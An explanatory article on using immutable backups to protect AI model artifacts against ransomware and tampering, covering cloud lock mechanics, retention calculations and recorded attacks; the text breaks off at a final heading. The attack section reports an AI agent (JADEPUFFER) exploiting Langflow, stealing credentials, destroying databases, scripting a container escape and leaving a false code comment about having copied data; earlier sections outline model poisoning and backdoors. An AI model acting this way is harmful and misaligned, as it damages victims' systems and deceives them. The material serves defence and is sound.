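# Immutable backups of AI model artifacts as a defence against tampering and ransomware

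## What model artifacts are and how they are attacked

An immutable backup is a separate copy of data that nobody can change or delete until a set date. Organisations keep these copies mainly as a defence against ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The copies sit in "write once, read many" (WORM) storage, which IBM, a seller of such storage, defines as technology that lets a user write data once and read it any number of times, for a set or indefinite period.

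Companies that train or run AI models can also use immutable backups to protect their model artifacts, which include all the files needed to run, rebuild or audit a model. An exact copy restored from backup can still misbehave if an intruder altered the model before the backup ran, and no engineer can check for this by reading through the model's billions of numbers. An immutable backup preserves files whether they are sound or damaged, and it does not stop a thief from reading them.

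### The files behind a working model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. Training is the expensive part. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a guide by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, calls weights a particularly critical component because they embody the computing power, prepared data and algorithmic work that went into them. An owner who still has the data, code and settings can train the model again, but at full cost. The result will probably be similar but not identical, because large clusters of chips add numbers in varying order and the rounding differences build up. Engineers can regenerate a compressed copy from the full weights in hours, but they cannot recover the full weights from a compressed copy.

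A checkpoint, the saved state of a model during training, often holds both the model's weights and the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights at each step. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, so its state can take more space than the model. A finished model runs without this state, but a team that loses it cannot recalculate it from the weights. The team can resume training with the averages reset to zero, though training may be unstable at first.

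Training data is hard to replace because web pages change or vanish, and the people who labelled examples would have to be paid again. If the raw data survives, the owner can use it and the code to rebuild the cleaned and processed versions. The weights can't replace lost training data, because attacks that extract it from a model recover only pieces. Evaluation data, the test questions and expected answers, takes up little room and is easy to forget, but the owner needs it to judge a restored model. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a guide to supply-chain risks from security agencies in eight countries, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), points out that a comparison against reference data is invalid if someone has corrupted the reference data too.

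The tokenizer is a small file that defines how text is split into numbered pieces. The weights work only with that exact numbering, and if it is shuffled, the model produces gibberish. Nobody can recover the numbering from the weights alone, so losing a tokenizer of a few megabytes can make several hundred gigabytes of weights unusable. A vector index stores passages from documents as lists of numbers, so that a program can find the passages closest to a user's question and give them to the model. If the index is lost, anyone with the documents and the model that made the lists can rebuild it for the price of the computing.

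Code and configuration files tend to survive an attack because programmers keep copies on their own machines. Registry metadata, which records what data each model version came from, which tests it passed and who approved it, has no such copies. If it is lost, staff have to piece it together from logs and memory, because a weights file contains no dependable record of its own origins. TechTarget's *Data lakehouse ransomware recovery strategies for AI* describes the same problem with large data tables. The common table formats use transaction logs to record which files make up a table, so an organisation that backs up the files without the logs must reconstruct the table by hand, even if every data file is intact.

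### Four kinds of harm

The most obvious harms are encryption and deletion, which make files unreadable or remove them. The owner usually finds out within hours. The attacker doesn't need malware, because a stolen password with deletion rights is enough. An attacker can also misuse an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners, describes a hypothetical insider who asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which it can do because it was carelessly given broad write access.

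Tampering, the unauthorised alteration of a stored file, is harder to notice than ransomware. NCSC-NZ and its partners distinguish changes that degrade a model generally, changes that bias it or make it perform worse on particular kinds of data, and backdoors, which leave the model behaving normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. They call all of these "model poisoning", though the attacker may never touch the training data. An attacker can also hide malicious code in the file that packages a model, so that the code runs when somebody loads the model.

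The usual check against tampering is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one bit of a 140-gigabyte weights file changes its hash. A manifest, which lists files with their hashes, lets the owner confirm that a restored set is complete and unaltered. The check cannot detect changes made before the hash was computed. NCSC-NZ and its partners note that it verifies a file against its source and does not detect changes made before publication. An intruder who can rewrite both the file and the manifest can also defeat the check.

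Poisoning happens earlier still, when an attacker alters training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA and its partners, describes two cheap ways to do this. The first exploits public datasets that are lists of web addresses, some of which are on expired domains. An attacker who buys those domains controls what later downloaders receive. Enough control for effective poisoning often costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. The second method exploits the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a known schedule. If an attacker makes a malicious edit just before a snapshot, everyone who downloads that snapshot receives the edit, even if volunteers revert it soon after. By one analysis, an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Hashes help against the first method, because the substituted file no longer matches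 what the dataset's curator saw, but not against the second, because the bad edit is already in the text when anyone computes a hash.

If a dataset is poisoned before it is backed up, an immutable backup preserves the poisoned data. In *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standards body ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It therefore recommends that they record the address and date of everything they collect, so that they can check whether a poisoning attack reported later reached their own data. An old, unalterable copy is useful as evidence for that check.

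The last harm is exfiltration, the theft of data by copying it out of a victim's systems. It leaves every file unchanged, so there is nothing to restore. Write-once storage doesn't prevent this copying because it restricts writing and deleting but not reading.

| Harm | State of the owner's files | What a locked copy does |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption or deletion | Unreadable or gone | Returns them as they stood at the last copy |
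| Tampering | Present, but different from the approved version | Returns the approved version if the copy is older than the change; otherwise preserves the change |
| Poisoning before training | Intact, with the damage learned into the weights | Keeps evidence; restoring the weights returns the same bad model |
| Theft | Intact | Nothing, and it adds a copy to guard |

### Backups, snapshots and replicas

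People use the terms "backup" and "snapshot" loosely, but the difference affects what survives an attack. A backup is a full copy that the owner keeps apart from the working system. A snapshot records the state of a storage system at one moment, usually on that same system. It is quick to make and takes up little space because it mostly records where the data is stored, and the system writes later changes elsewhere. IBM observes that organisations take snapshots more often than backups, which gives them more points to restore from. But a snapshot on the same hardware as the original can be lost along with it.

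A replica is a second live copy that software keeps identical to the first. Replication protects against the loss of a site, such as in a fire, but it copies malicious changes as promptly as legitimate ones. Suppose a company stores its model weights in Frankfurt and replicates every change to Dublin within a minute. If an intruder with a stolen password overwrites the Frankfurt file with an encrypted version at 2:00 a.m., the Dublin copy is also unusable by 2:01. More replicas would not help, because they would receive the same change. If the intruder instead altered a few thousand weights, the replicas would still match, and someone might take that as a sign that the file was intact. In either case, a locked backup from midnight would still hold the earlier file, because later writes could not change it.

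Two measures describe how good a recovery is. The recovery point is how much recent work the owner loses. If the last backup ran at midnight and the attack comes at six in the evening, the owner loses 18 hours of training. The recovery time is how long restoring takes. Moving ten terabytes over a link of ten gigabits per second takes at least about two and a quarter hours, and testing the restored files adds to that.

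For tampering, the age of the oldest copy matters more than either. If an intruder changed a file 60 days ago and each locked copy expires after 30 days, every surviving copy contains the change. The retention period (how long the lock holds) therefore has to exceed the detection delay (the time between the first harmful change and its discovery). IBM, which sells longer retention, estimates that ransomware attackers often spend months or even years inside a network before striking.

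### From records rules to ransomware

Write-once media began as a way to protect financial records from falsification. In the 1980s manufacturers sold optical discs on which a laser made permanent marks. In 1997 the US Securities and Exchange Commission allowed brokers to keep required records electronically, provided that they used a format that could not be rewritten or erased. The concern was that a firm might alter the records of its own past trades. In 2003 the Commission also accepted ordinary disks if built-in hardware and software controls prevented overwriting. Write-once storage then no longer required a special disc, so cloud companies could offer it as a setting, as Amazon did for its S3 storage service in 2018.

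Ransomware attackers learned to use administrators' stolen passwords to destroy backups before encrypting anything, so that victims had no alternative to paying. The lock was originally designed to restrain dishonest insiders, but it also works against outsiders posing as insiders. Its original purpose also explains why some lock modes restrict even the account owner.

### Official advice on locked copies for AI

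The clearest official recommendation for AI systems is one sentence in the 2024 guide by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under the heading of high availability and disaster recovery, the agencies advise using "an immutable backup storage system, depending on the requirements of the system", so that nobody can change any object, "especially log data". The recommendation includes no retention period, no rule on who may lift a lock and no instruction to practise restoring. The emphasis on logs suggests that the agencies had investigation in mind at least as much as recovery.

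Elsewhere in the guide, the NSA and its partners tell organisations to hash and encrypt each release of a model, archive the copies in a tamper-proof location, and keep the hashes or the encryption keys in a separate vault. They also want operators to be able to return quickly to the "last known good state" after a bad update or a compromise. Together, these measures make up most of an immutable backup scheme for weights, although another item, on irretrievable deletion, conflicts with it. In its press release, the NSA (2024) names a narrower audience than the guide's title implies: owners of national security systems and defence contractors that deploy AI built by somebody else. These organisations seldom have training checkpoints or optimizer state to lose, so developers have to work out how the advice applies to those artifacts.

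Later guidance has not built much on that one sentence. None of the ten general practices that the NSA and its partners recommended for AI data in May 2025 is a backup. The closest is a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger of changes to the data. NCSC-NZ and its partners advise keeping a registry of model versions that have passed testing, but do not specify how to store them. ETSI's standard goes further on recovery. It requires operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and recommends but does not require that they make sure they can restore a known good state. Only tests can show that a saved state was good, because a lock can establish only that it is old and unaltered. ETSI separately requires operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use.

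The 2026 guidance on AI agents from ASD's ACSC and its partners also calls for version histories and a way to return to known-good behaviour, but does not specify a type of storage. Two months later, ASD's ACSC came closer to the 2024 wording in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), which tells governments and large enterprises to rehearse their recovery from an attack using recent, tested backups that intruders cannot read, alter or delete. That advice concerns ordinary computer systems attacked by people using AI, and it would apply to a model's weights only as one more set of files.

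## How write-once storage enforces its locks

In cloud storage, software enforces a write-once lock. The service refuses requests to delete or change a locked copy before a stored date. The strength of the lock depends on which requests the service checks against that date, and the large providers differ on this.

### Amazon S3 Object Lock, step by step

S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), keeps each file as an object in a container called a bucket. Its write-once feature, Object Lock, works only in buckets with versioning, which keeps the old version of an object when somebody uploads a new one under the same name. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, each lock applies to one version, and S3 stores it with that version as a retain-until date. The owner can give a date with each upload or set a default period for the bucket, which S3 counts from when it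 created the version. Once Object Lock is on for a bucket, nobody can turn it off or suspend versioning there, according to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*.

Suppose an engineer uploads a weights file on 1 March with a 30-day lock, and on 16 March an intruder uploads an encrypted file under the same name. S3 accepts the upload and makes the encrypted file the current version, so any program that requests the weights by name now receives it. The original remains stored as an earlier version, locked until 31 March. Object Lock therefore preserves the approved weights but does not prevent a production system from loading a different file. A program that needs the approved file should request it by its version ID.

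Deletion can mislead people in a similar way. An intruder who asks S3 to delete an object by name gets a success message, but S3 has only added a "delete marker". The object disappears from ordinary listings, but all its versions remain. If the intruder tries to delete a specific locked version, S3 returns an "access denied" error. An intruder with a stolen password can therefore make a bucket of locked backups look empty within minutes, and a responder who doesn't know to list the old versions may conclude that the backup has failed.

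Each retention period has one of two modes. In governance mode, a user with a bypass permission can delete the locked version or shorten its retention period by adding a header to the request. AWS's web console adds this header automatically, so such a user can remove a locked backup there with an ordinary deletion. In compliance mode, no user can delete the locked version, shorten its retention period or switch it to governance mode, including the root user, who has full control of the account.

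Anyone with permission to set retention can lengthen it to up to 100 years. An intruder with that permission could lock terabytes of junk at the owner's expense. The owner can cap the retention period with a bucket policy, a set of rules that S3 applies to every request for that bucket.

A legal hold gives the same protection without an end date. It is independent of the retention period, so a version stays locked while a hold remains, even after its retention period ends. But any user with the hold permission can remove it, which ends the protection at once unless a retention period is still running.

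In September 2026 Amazon added a hybrid of the two, described in AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026), that lets the retention period start at a future event. The version stays locked while an "event hold" is on, and releasing the hold starts a countdown whose length the owner chose beforehand. AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events* applies this to ransomware. With a 30-day countdown in compliance mode, an intruder who wants to destroy a backup must first release its hold and then wait 30 days, and no user can shorten the wait. The release can also trigger a notification, so the owner can investigate while the data still exists.

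### Azure, Google Cloud, snapshots and tape

Microsoft Azure starts every new retention policy in an unlocked state. An unlocked policy blocks deletion and overwriting of files, but an administrator can shorten or remove it. Microsoft recommends the unlocked state only for short tests and advises customers to lock the policy, typically within 24 hours. Once the policy is locked, nobody can shorten or remove it. An unlocked policy is about as strong as S3's governance mode, since both depend on who holds which permission. The extortion group Storm-0501 tried to remove immutability policies before it wiped a victim's Azure storage.

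Google Cloud's Bucket Lock applies one retention policy to a whole bucket, and the company warns that locking the policy is irreversible. The policy covers existing files as well as new ones. If an owner sets a one-year retention period, a month-old file is protected for another 11 months, and a two-year-old file gets no protection. To protect an archive of old models, the owner has to choose a period longer than the age of the oldest file worth keeping. Google Cloud also offers a separate lock for individual objects.

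All three services refuse to delete a locked copy permanently, or to shorten its lock, before the date. They differ in other ways:

| Event | S3, compliance mode | Azure, locked container policy | Google Cloud, locked bucket policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload under an existing name | Accepts it as a new version and keeps the old one | Refuses it | Refuses it, unless versioning keeps the old copy |
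| Files already there when the owner sets a default | Get no lock until the owner runs a separate job | Get a lock that counts from their creation | Get a lock that counts from their creation |
| Extending the lock | Any number of times, up to 100 years | Five times, up to 400 years | Any number of times, up to 100 years |
| After the date passes | Users can delete or overwrite | Users can delete but not overwrite | Users can delete or overwrite |
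| Deleting what surrounds the files | Closing the AWS account leads to deletion after 90 days | Deleting the storage account fails while files remain | A project owner must first remove a safety catch |

A default lock protects only files stored after it is turned on, which is easy to overlook. A company's older models can still be deleted until it locks them separately. For existing files, AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock* directs customers to S3 Batch Operations, which can lock billions of objects in one job.

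A provider can also apply a date lock to snapshots of disks and databases. The AWS Backup service keeps these snapshots in vaults. An ordinary vault may have a governance lock, a compliance lock or none. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a stricter type, which always has a compliance lock of at least seven days and keeps its contents in an account owned by the backup service. By contrast, a locked snapshot on a company's own storage array still shares the array's hardware and often its administrators.

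Offline tape depends much less on software. A tape drive rejects attempts to overwrite recorded data on a write-once cartridge, and an intruder can't reach a cartridge on a shelf over a network. The cartridge has no expiry date or permission settings to get wrong. However, anyone who can pick it up can destroy it, and someone has to fetch and load it before a restore can begin. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to keep offline copies after a series of incidents in which all of the victims' backups were online. ZDNet's *Ransomware victims thought their backups were safe. They were wrong* reports the agency's account that the attackers encrypted those backups along with everything else.

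### The guarantee and the people behind it

S3's compliance mode locks a version until its retain-until date passes on AWS's clock. Until then, S3 rejects every request, from any user, to delete the version, change its contents, shorten its lock or weaken its mode. If the version is also under a legal hold, S3 rejects deletion and overwriting until an authorised user lifts the hold. S3 still accepts requests to read the version, put a new version or a delete marker on top of it, and lengthen the lock.

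Write-once locks match the first principle in the NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, which is that backups should withstand destructive actions. The NCSC suggests achieving this by blocking any request to delete or alter a backup after it is created.

The owner still has to trust several parties. AWS's staff or software could break the lock, because only that software enforces it. Anyone who can close the account can end the protection, and anyone who controls the encryption key can make the copy unreadable. The person or program that wrote the copy could also have written a tampered one, which S3 would protect in the same way.

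Outside assessments give some assurance about the provider. Cohasset Associates, a records-management consultancy, has assessed the locks of S3 and Azure against US rules for financial records; Microsoft hired the firm for the Azure assessment. Cohasset's *MinIO Object Storage* similarly found that the compliance mode of MinIO, storage software that organisations can run on their own servers, meets the requirements "when properly configured". Because these reports compare a product's functions with record-keeping rules, they are good evidence that the lock exists and works as documented, but weaker evidence that it would withstand an intruder who controls the underlying servers or account.

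### Gaps in the lock and ways to narrow them

Weak settings are probably the easiest gap to exploit, since an attacker does not have to attack the lock itself. In S3, a bucket's default lock applies only to uploads that specify no lock of their own. If the default is 77 days, a compromised backup program can still upload a copy with a one-day lock. AWS therefore warns that a default is not an enforcement control, and tells customers to add a policy that rejects uploads with the wrong settings. A resource control policy is stronger, because it applies across an organisation's accounts and the administrator of a single account cannot override it.

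Azure also has two traps. Microsoft's *Version-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* explains that a policy set on one file during upload stays unlocked until somebody locks it, even if the container's default policy is locked. If Azure switches to a second region after an outage, any policy changes made since the last synchronisation are missing there, and the owner has to make them again.

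#### Encryption keys

Cloud services encrypt stored files, and Object Lock does not protect the keys. A customer who manages a key in AWS's key service can schedule its deletion with a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. AWS makes the key unusable as soon as the wait begins. When the wait is over, the data is normally unrecoverable. An intruder with rights over the key can therefore ruin a copy in about a week, however long its lock lasts, unless somebody notices and cancels the deletion. (Some owners destroy keys on purpose, as a way to delete data that a lock would otherwise keep.)

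Google Cloud closes most of this gap by refusing to destroy a key that encrypts any object under a locked retention policy. An intruder can still disable the key, which immediately blocks reading, but the owner can enable it again.

On AWS the owner can narrow the gap in two ways. One is to keep the keys in a separate account with its own administrators, as AWS recommends for its isolated vaults, so that an intruder has to break into both that account and the backup account. The other is to use a key that AWS owns, which is the default for those vaults. No customer can delete such a key, but the owner then relies on AWS for the storage, the lock and the key.

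#### Closure of the account

The one documented exception to compliance mode is that closing the AWS account eventually deletes everything in it. AWS keeps a closed account for 90 days before deleting its content, and during that time the owner can reopen it through customer support after paying any outstanding balance. Companies often group their accounts into an organisation, and an administrator of its management account can close the others. A separate backup account in the same organisation therefore protects against an intruder who controls only the production account, but not against one who controls the management account.

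The other providers reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Azure refuses to delete a storage account that contains a locked policy, but not one whose policy is unlocked, according to Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*. If the customer stops paying, the ordinary contract terms determine what happens to the data. Google automatically places a "lien" on a project with a locked bucket, which prevents the project from being deleted. A project owner can remove the lien, so someone who steals that owner's password can too.

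The best remedy is a second locked copy in an account that no administrator of the first can reach, ideally in a different organisation with its own login system. AWS points out that companies frequently use the same credentials for backup and production systems, so one stolen login opens both. In its example, an intruder gains root access to the backup account. The locked backups remain intact, but the owner cannot reach them until AWS support restores access.

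In June 2025, AWS introduced multi-party approval as another way to access the isolated vaults (AWS, 2025). The company names a group of trusted people in advance and links them to the vault. If it loses access to its account, a colleague can request access to the vault from a separate recovery account and start the restore there once enough of the group agree. This works even after an intruder has closed the original account, but only until the 90 days are up, and the approvers can't extend that period.

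Deletion can also require approval. With the event holds described earlier, an owner can let one identity release a hold and another delete the version after the countdown that follows. This requires two people only if no single administrator can use both identities or change their permissions. Even if one administrator can, compliance mode still enforces the countdown.

#### Clocks and disasters

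A lock that expires on a set date is reliable only if the storage system's clock is right. Amazon's customers cannot set S3's clock, but the people who run self-hosted storage servers can usually set theirs. If the software trusts the server's time, moving it forward a year would make most locks expire immediately. An owner can reduce this risk by checking the time against several independent sources, raising an alarm on sudden jumps, and giving the storage servers different administrators from the rest of the network. Those administrators could still erase the disks directly, which no setting in the storage software can prevent.

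Locks don't stop fire, flood or sabotage from destroying the disks, so the owner needs a copy somewhere else. S3 can replicate locked objects, along with their locks, to another region. In the earlier example of Frankfurt and Dublin, the encrypted file would then arrive in Dublin as a new version, and both buckets would keep the good version until its lock expires.

### How long the lock must last

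The retention period has to exceed the detection delay, D, by a margin that depends on the interval between backups, Δ, and the time from detection to a completed restore, T.

Call the moment of the first harmful change day 0. The last clean backup ran before that, and in the worst case it ran almost a full interval before, on day −Δ. The owner discovers the change on day D and finishes restoring on day D + T. The clean copy has to survive until then, when its age is D + T − (−Δ). The retention period R must therefore satisfy:

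R ≥ Δ + D + T

Suppose a company backs up its models every 7 days, takes 60 days to notice tampering, and needs 10 days to find, restore and test a clean copy. The lock must last at least 7 + 60 + 10 = 77 days. With a 30-day lock, the last clean copy could lose its protection 23 days after the tampering, which is 37 days before the company notices. Even a backup made minutes before the tampering would lose its lock about 30 days after it.

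The 30-day lock can fail here because the copy becomes deletable when the lock expires. The copy survives if nobody deletes it, but many owners set up rules that automatically delete old backups on expiry to save money, and an intruder who still has access on day 23 can also delete it.

Most of the 77 days come from the detection delay, so if the company backed up daily instead of weekly, the minimum would fall only to 71 days. Frequent backups also mean the owner loses less recent work, as James L (2019), a security researcher at the NCSC, notes in a post on cloud backups. If one weekly backup fails without anyone noticing, the real interval is 14 days and the minimum rises to 84.

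D is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance how long an intruder will go unnoticed. An average is a poor choice because a large share of incidents can go unnoticed for longer. The owner should choose a value near the longest that seems plausible, even though storage will cost more. If tampering could go unnoticed for 180 days, the same company would need 197 days of retention.

Owners can shorten the fixed period somewhat by managing locks actively. A responder who discovers an attack can extend the lock on every surviving copy at once, so that T no longer matters, but it would be unwise to count on having a working login during an attack. AWS describes a weekly job that renews locks before their remaining time falls below a chosen minimum, but it renews only the current version of each object. If an intruder uploads a tampered model under the same name, the job will renew the lock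 on the tampered version and let the lock on the clean one run out, so the minimum has to cover at least D + T, or 70 days in this example.

With event holds, a 70-day countdown is also enough if the owner releases each version's hold when the next version replaces it, because the countdown on the last clean copy then starts no earlier than day 0. A version that nobody replaces stays locked indefinitely, which suits a finished model that remains in service for years.

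### Backing up a model registry at one consistent point

A retention period protects a model only if the backup contains all of it. A model registry, the catalogue of a team's model versions, normally keeps its contents in two places. A database holds records such as training settings and test results, and an object store such as S3 holds the files. In *AI Backup & Recovery*, a 2026 article for the backup seller Bacula Systems, Morrison argues that conventional backup products treat the two as unrelated and save them at different times.

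An insurer that fine-tunes a language model to sort claims might export its model registry's database at 1:00 a.m. and copy the model files at 3:00. If an engineer deletes the files of version 11 and registers version 12 at 2:00, the restored database will list version 11, whose files are missing, and omit version 12, whose files are present. The database export and the copied files are both undamaged and would pass a hash check, but the insurer can no longer show which data it used to fine-tune version 12 or whether that version passed its tests.

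To avoid this, the insurer first freezes version 12. Nobody may change its files after registration, and any correction becomes version 13. The backup program then lists everything the version needs: weights, tokenizer, configuration, code, fine-tuning data and evaluation data. Many teams fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only on top of a particular base model. If the version uses an adapter, the list must include the base model, because its publisher may withdraw or replace the public copy.

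Next, the program exports the database in a single transaction, so every table reflects the database at the same moment. It checks that each file in the record for version 12 exists and has the expected hash. Then it writes a manifest with the name, hash and storage version ID of every file, including the database export. If a file has changed or disappeared since the export, the program starts again.

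The program now copies the set to a bucket in a separate account, using a login that can add files there but cannot delete them or change their locks. S3 requires a checksum with every upload that carries a lock, which catches damage in transit. The program uploads the manifest last, so a set without one is clearly incomplete. The insurer also keeps the manifest's hash somewhere the backup login can't write to, so an intruder who takes over the program cannot quietly upload a new manifest to match altered files.

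All the files should have the same retain-until date, at least 77 days after the database export in the example above, because the set is complete only until the first lock expires. Mistakes are easy to make with training data, which is often large and changes little between versions. Suppose the insurer locked its data for 77 days along with version 11, and the program backs up a new version five weeks later without copying the data again because it hasn't changed. The new weights have 77 days of protection, but the data they came from has only 42. The program has to extend the old lock whenever it reuses a file.

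Programs often upload large weights files to Google Cloud as several pieces in parallel, then join them into one file and delete the pieces. Google Cloud advises against this method for buckets with a retention policy, because the policy also locks the temporary pieces and the customer has to store them for the full retention period. On Azure, programs that create a file and then add to it will fail in a locked container unless the owner has allowed appending.

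Consistency is also a problem for checkpoints from large training runs, because many machines each write a part of the same checkpoint. A backup that mixes parts from different training steps is useless. Training software commonly writes a small index file after all the parts of a checkpoint are complete. A backup program that waits for this file and copies only the parts it lists will get a consistent set without stopping the training run. Morrison's claim that storage snapshots cannot, by design, capture all the machines at the same logical moment is therefore too strong.

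## What recorded attacks show

In real attacks, intruders have destroyed backups and tried to remove the locks protecting them, and at least one piece of ransomware specifically targets model files. The public record is thin and consists mostly of security vendors' accounts of attacks on unnamed victims. None of these accounts describes an owner restoring lost AI models from a locked copy, and much of the evidence concerns ordinary business data in the same storage services.

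### The first JADEPUFFER attack

In late June 2026 an AI agent broke into a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models, then destroyed databases on another server. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls this the first documented ransomware attack that a language model carried out from start to finish. Michael Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, the cloud security company that named the attacker JADEPUFFER. He told CyberScoop that a human had still chosen the victim and set up the attacker's servers (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*).

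The agent got in through a flaw that lets anyone run code on a Langflow server without a password. A fix had been available for over a year, according to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*. The agent collected passwords and cloud keys, then logged in to the database server with an administrator's password. Clark could not establish where that password came from. On the database server, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals, along with the table that held their earlier versions. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying and would have needed a backup. Clark does not say whether the victim had one.

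The agent also found a MinIO storage server that still had its default login. It listed the server's buckets, including some for backups and machine-learning files, and took a file of credentials. Clark does not report that it deleted anything. But the default login gives administrator access, so an attacker could have destroyed any unlocked backups there with that login alone.

When a login it had created failed, the agent found the fault and submitted a working correction within 31 seconds. An owner facing an attack that fast cannot count on having time to lock the backups after the first alarm.

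According to a comment in its code, the agent had copied the databases to another server before deleting them, but Clark found no evidence of a copy. A victim who believed the comment might have paid for data that the attacker did not have.

### ENCFORGE, ransomware for model files

In July the attacker returned to the same Langflow server with a new program called ENCFORGE, which *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes as ransomware built for AI systems. It selects files using a list of about 180 file extensions. The list covers PyTorch and TensorFlow checkpoints, weights in the safetensors and GGUF formats, FAISS vector indices, and the Parquet, Arrow and TFRecord files that often hold training data. It also includes ".model", which some tokenizers use. Other entries have little to do with AI, such as those for Apple's office documents and password stores.

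Clark's best evidence of intent is the program's help text, which gives fine-tuning adapters as an example of further file types an operator can add. There would be little reason to include that example in a general-purpose program.

ENCFORGE encrypts only parts of each file, which makes the file unusable much faster than encrypting all of it would. This method suits weights files of a hundred gigabytes or more. The program contains no code for network connections or cloud storage, so it cannot copy files out, and the attacker can pressure the victim only through the damage to the files.

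ENCFORGE cannot by itself reach a backup that the infected machine does not see as a disk, such as an ordinary S3 bucket. It can encrypt anything that does appear as a disk, including shared storage, so an older model version in the next folder would be lost too. Its Windows code also deletes shadow copies, the snapshots that Windows keeps on the same computer. But the agent that delivers ENCFORGE searched for cloud keys before it tried to fetch the ransomware, and with the right keys it could delete unlocked backups in the cloud.

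#### Whether it encrypted anything

ENCFORGE probably never ran in the attack that Clark observed. The agent tried to download it and failed, possibly because it left out the dot at the start of the file's name on the attacker's server. Sysdig's researchers later downloaded the program using the correct name.

After the failed download, the agent spent five minutes and 24 seconds writing scripts to escape from the container, the isolated environment where Langflow ran, and start ENCFORGE on the underlying machine. The last script was supposed to copy ENCFORGE from the folder where the download should have put it, but Clark reports no later successful download. The script ends by counting encrypted files, but Clark gives no count. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026), a news report based on Clark's findings, nevertheless describes the encryption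 as having happened.

#### A victim or a decoy

The Langflow server was probably a honeypot, a decoy that researchers leave open to attack so they can watch. Clark never says so, but the first report mentions "planted" text that the agent read and acted on, and a stolen file that landed "inside the jail", where the system logged it as a captured artifact. The server also still had the same flaw when the attacker came back, after Sysdig had published an account of the first break-in. A real owner who knew of that break-in would probably have fixed the flaw.

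The database server in the June attack was probably real, since Clark calls it the victim's production server and blacks out the names of its customer databases. However, Clark reconstructs that part of the attack from commands captured on the Langflow server, without an account from the victim. The Decoder points out that neither the victim, the police nor another security firm had confirmed the story, and that Sysdig sells products to detect such attacks.

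Clark takes one label in the agent's last script as a sign that the attacker was tracking this machine as part of a wider campaign. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Sysdig disclosed a single session, named no organisation and gave no evidence of ENCFORGE anywhere else. Sysdig has the program and has published its hashes for others to check, so the case is good evidence that somebody has built ransomware for model files, but not that anyone has lost a model to it.

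#### Whether an encrypted model can be restored

Clark writes that, unlike the usual targets of ransomware, "encrypted AI model artifacts cannot be restored after they are wiped". This contradicts the rest of the report, where Clark explains that an owner with a backup can return to the state at the time of the backup, and advises owners to keep offline or immutable snapshots of their production models. In the conclusion, Clark writes only that encrypted models "often" cannot be restored.

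A weights file is no harder to restore than a spreadsheet. But Clark is right that a backup may be weeks or months behind, and that the missing training is expensive to repeat (Clark estimates $75,000 to $500,000 per model). How much this matters depends on whether the model is finished. Suppose a company releases version 12 of a model on 1 June, backs it up that day, and loses its storage to ransomware on 20 July. The company can restore version 12 exactly, because finished weights do not change, but it loses its work on version 13 since the last checkpoint it backed up.

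Clark's warning about training data is sounder. Many companies keep the data on the same machine as the model, so they lose both in one attack and cannot retrain until they reconstruct the data. A company that backs up only its weights can restore its current model but may not be able to train the next version. The same applies to vector indices and the documents they are built from.

### Storm-0501 and Azure's immutability policies

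The best account of an intruder encountering immutable storage is Microsoft's August 2025 description of an attack by the extortion group Storm-0501 on a large company with several subsidiaries. The intruder took over an administrator's account that lacked multifactor authentication and used it to become owner of all the Azure subscriptions it could reach. The intruder then mapped the company's data stores and their protections, including the immutability policies.

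The intruder first copied the data out of the company's storage accounts, then began deleting disk snapshots, virtual machine restore points, backup resources and whole storage accounts in bulk. Storage accounts were the main target in all the group's other attacks on Azure customers that Microsoft had investigated.

Some deletions failed because resource locks or immutability policies protected the data. A resource lock is an Azure setting that guards against accidental deletion, and an owner can remove it. The intruder tried to delete both kinds of protection, succeeded with several of each, and then erased the data they had protected. The intruder could not remove other immutability policies, and the data under them remained.

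Microsoft does not say whether the deleted policies had been locked. In Azure, an administrator can remove a policy until it is locked, after which nobody can, so the deleted policies were probably unlocked and the ones that held were probably locked. If so, the locks worked as documented, and the company lost data where it had set up a policy but had not locked it. A company that keeps its model weights under an unlocked policy would be just as exposed to an intruder with an owner's rights.

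The intruder then tried to make the remaining data unreadable by creating a new encryption key in the company's own Azure environment, encrypting the protected storage with it, and deleting the key. This failed because Azure lets customers recover a deleted key, for 90 days by default. The company still had to recover the key within that time. The immutability policies had stopped the intruder from deleting the files, but this separate safeguard on the key kept them readable. Microsoft recommends that customers also turn on purge protection, which prevents anyone from permanently deleting a key before the recovery period ends.

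None of this helped with the stolen data. The intruder demanded a ransom from the company through Microsoft Teams, using an employee account it had taken over.

Microsoft has an interest in this story because it sells both Azure and the security software whose patchy coverage, by its account, made the attack harder to detect. The failed encryption also reflects well on one of Azure's default settings. But Microsoft had little to gain from disclosing that an intruder had deleted immutability policies, so that part is more believable. It gives no figure for how much data survived and doesn't say whether the victim restored its systems or paid a ransom.

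### Codefinger and older versions in S3

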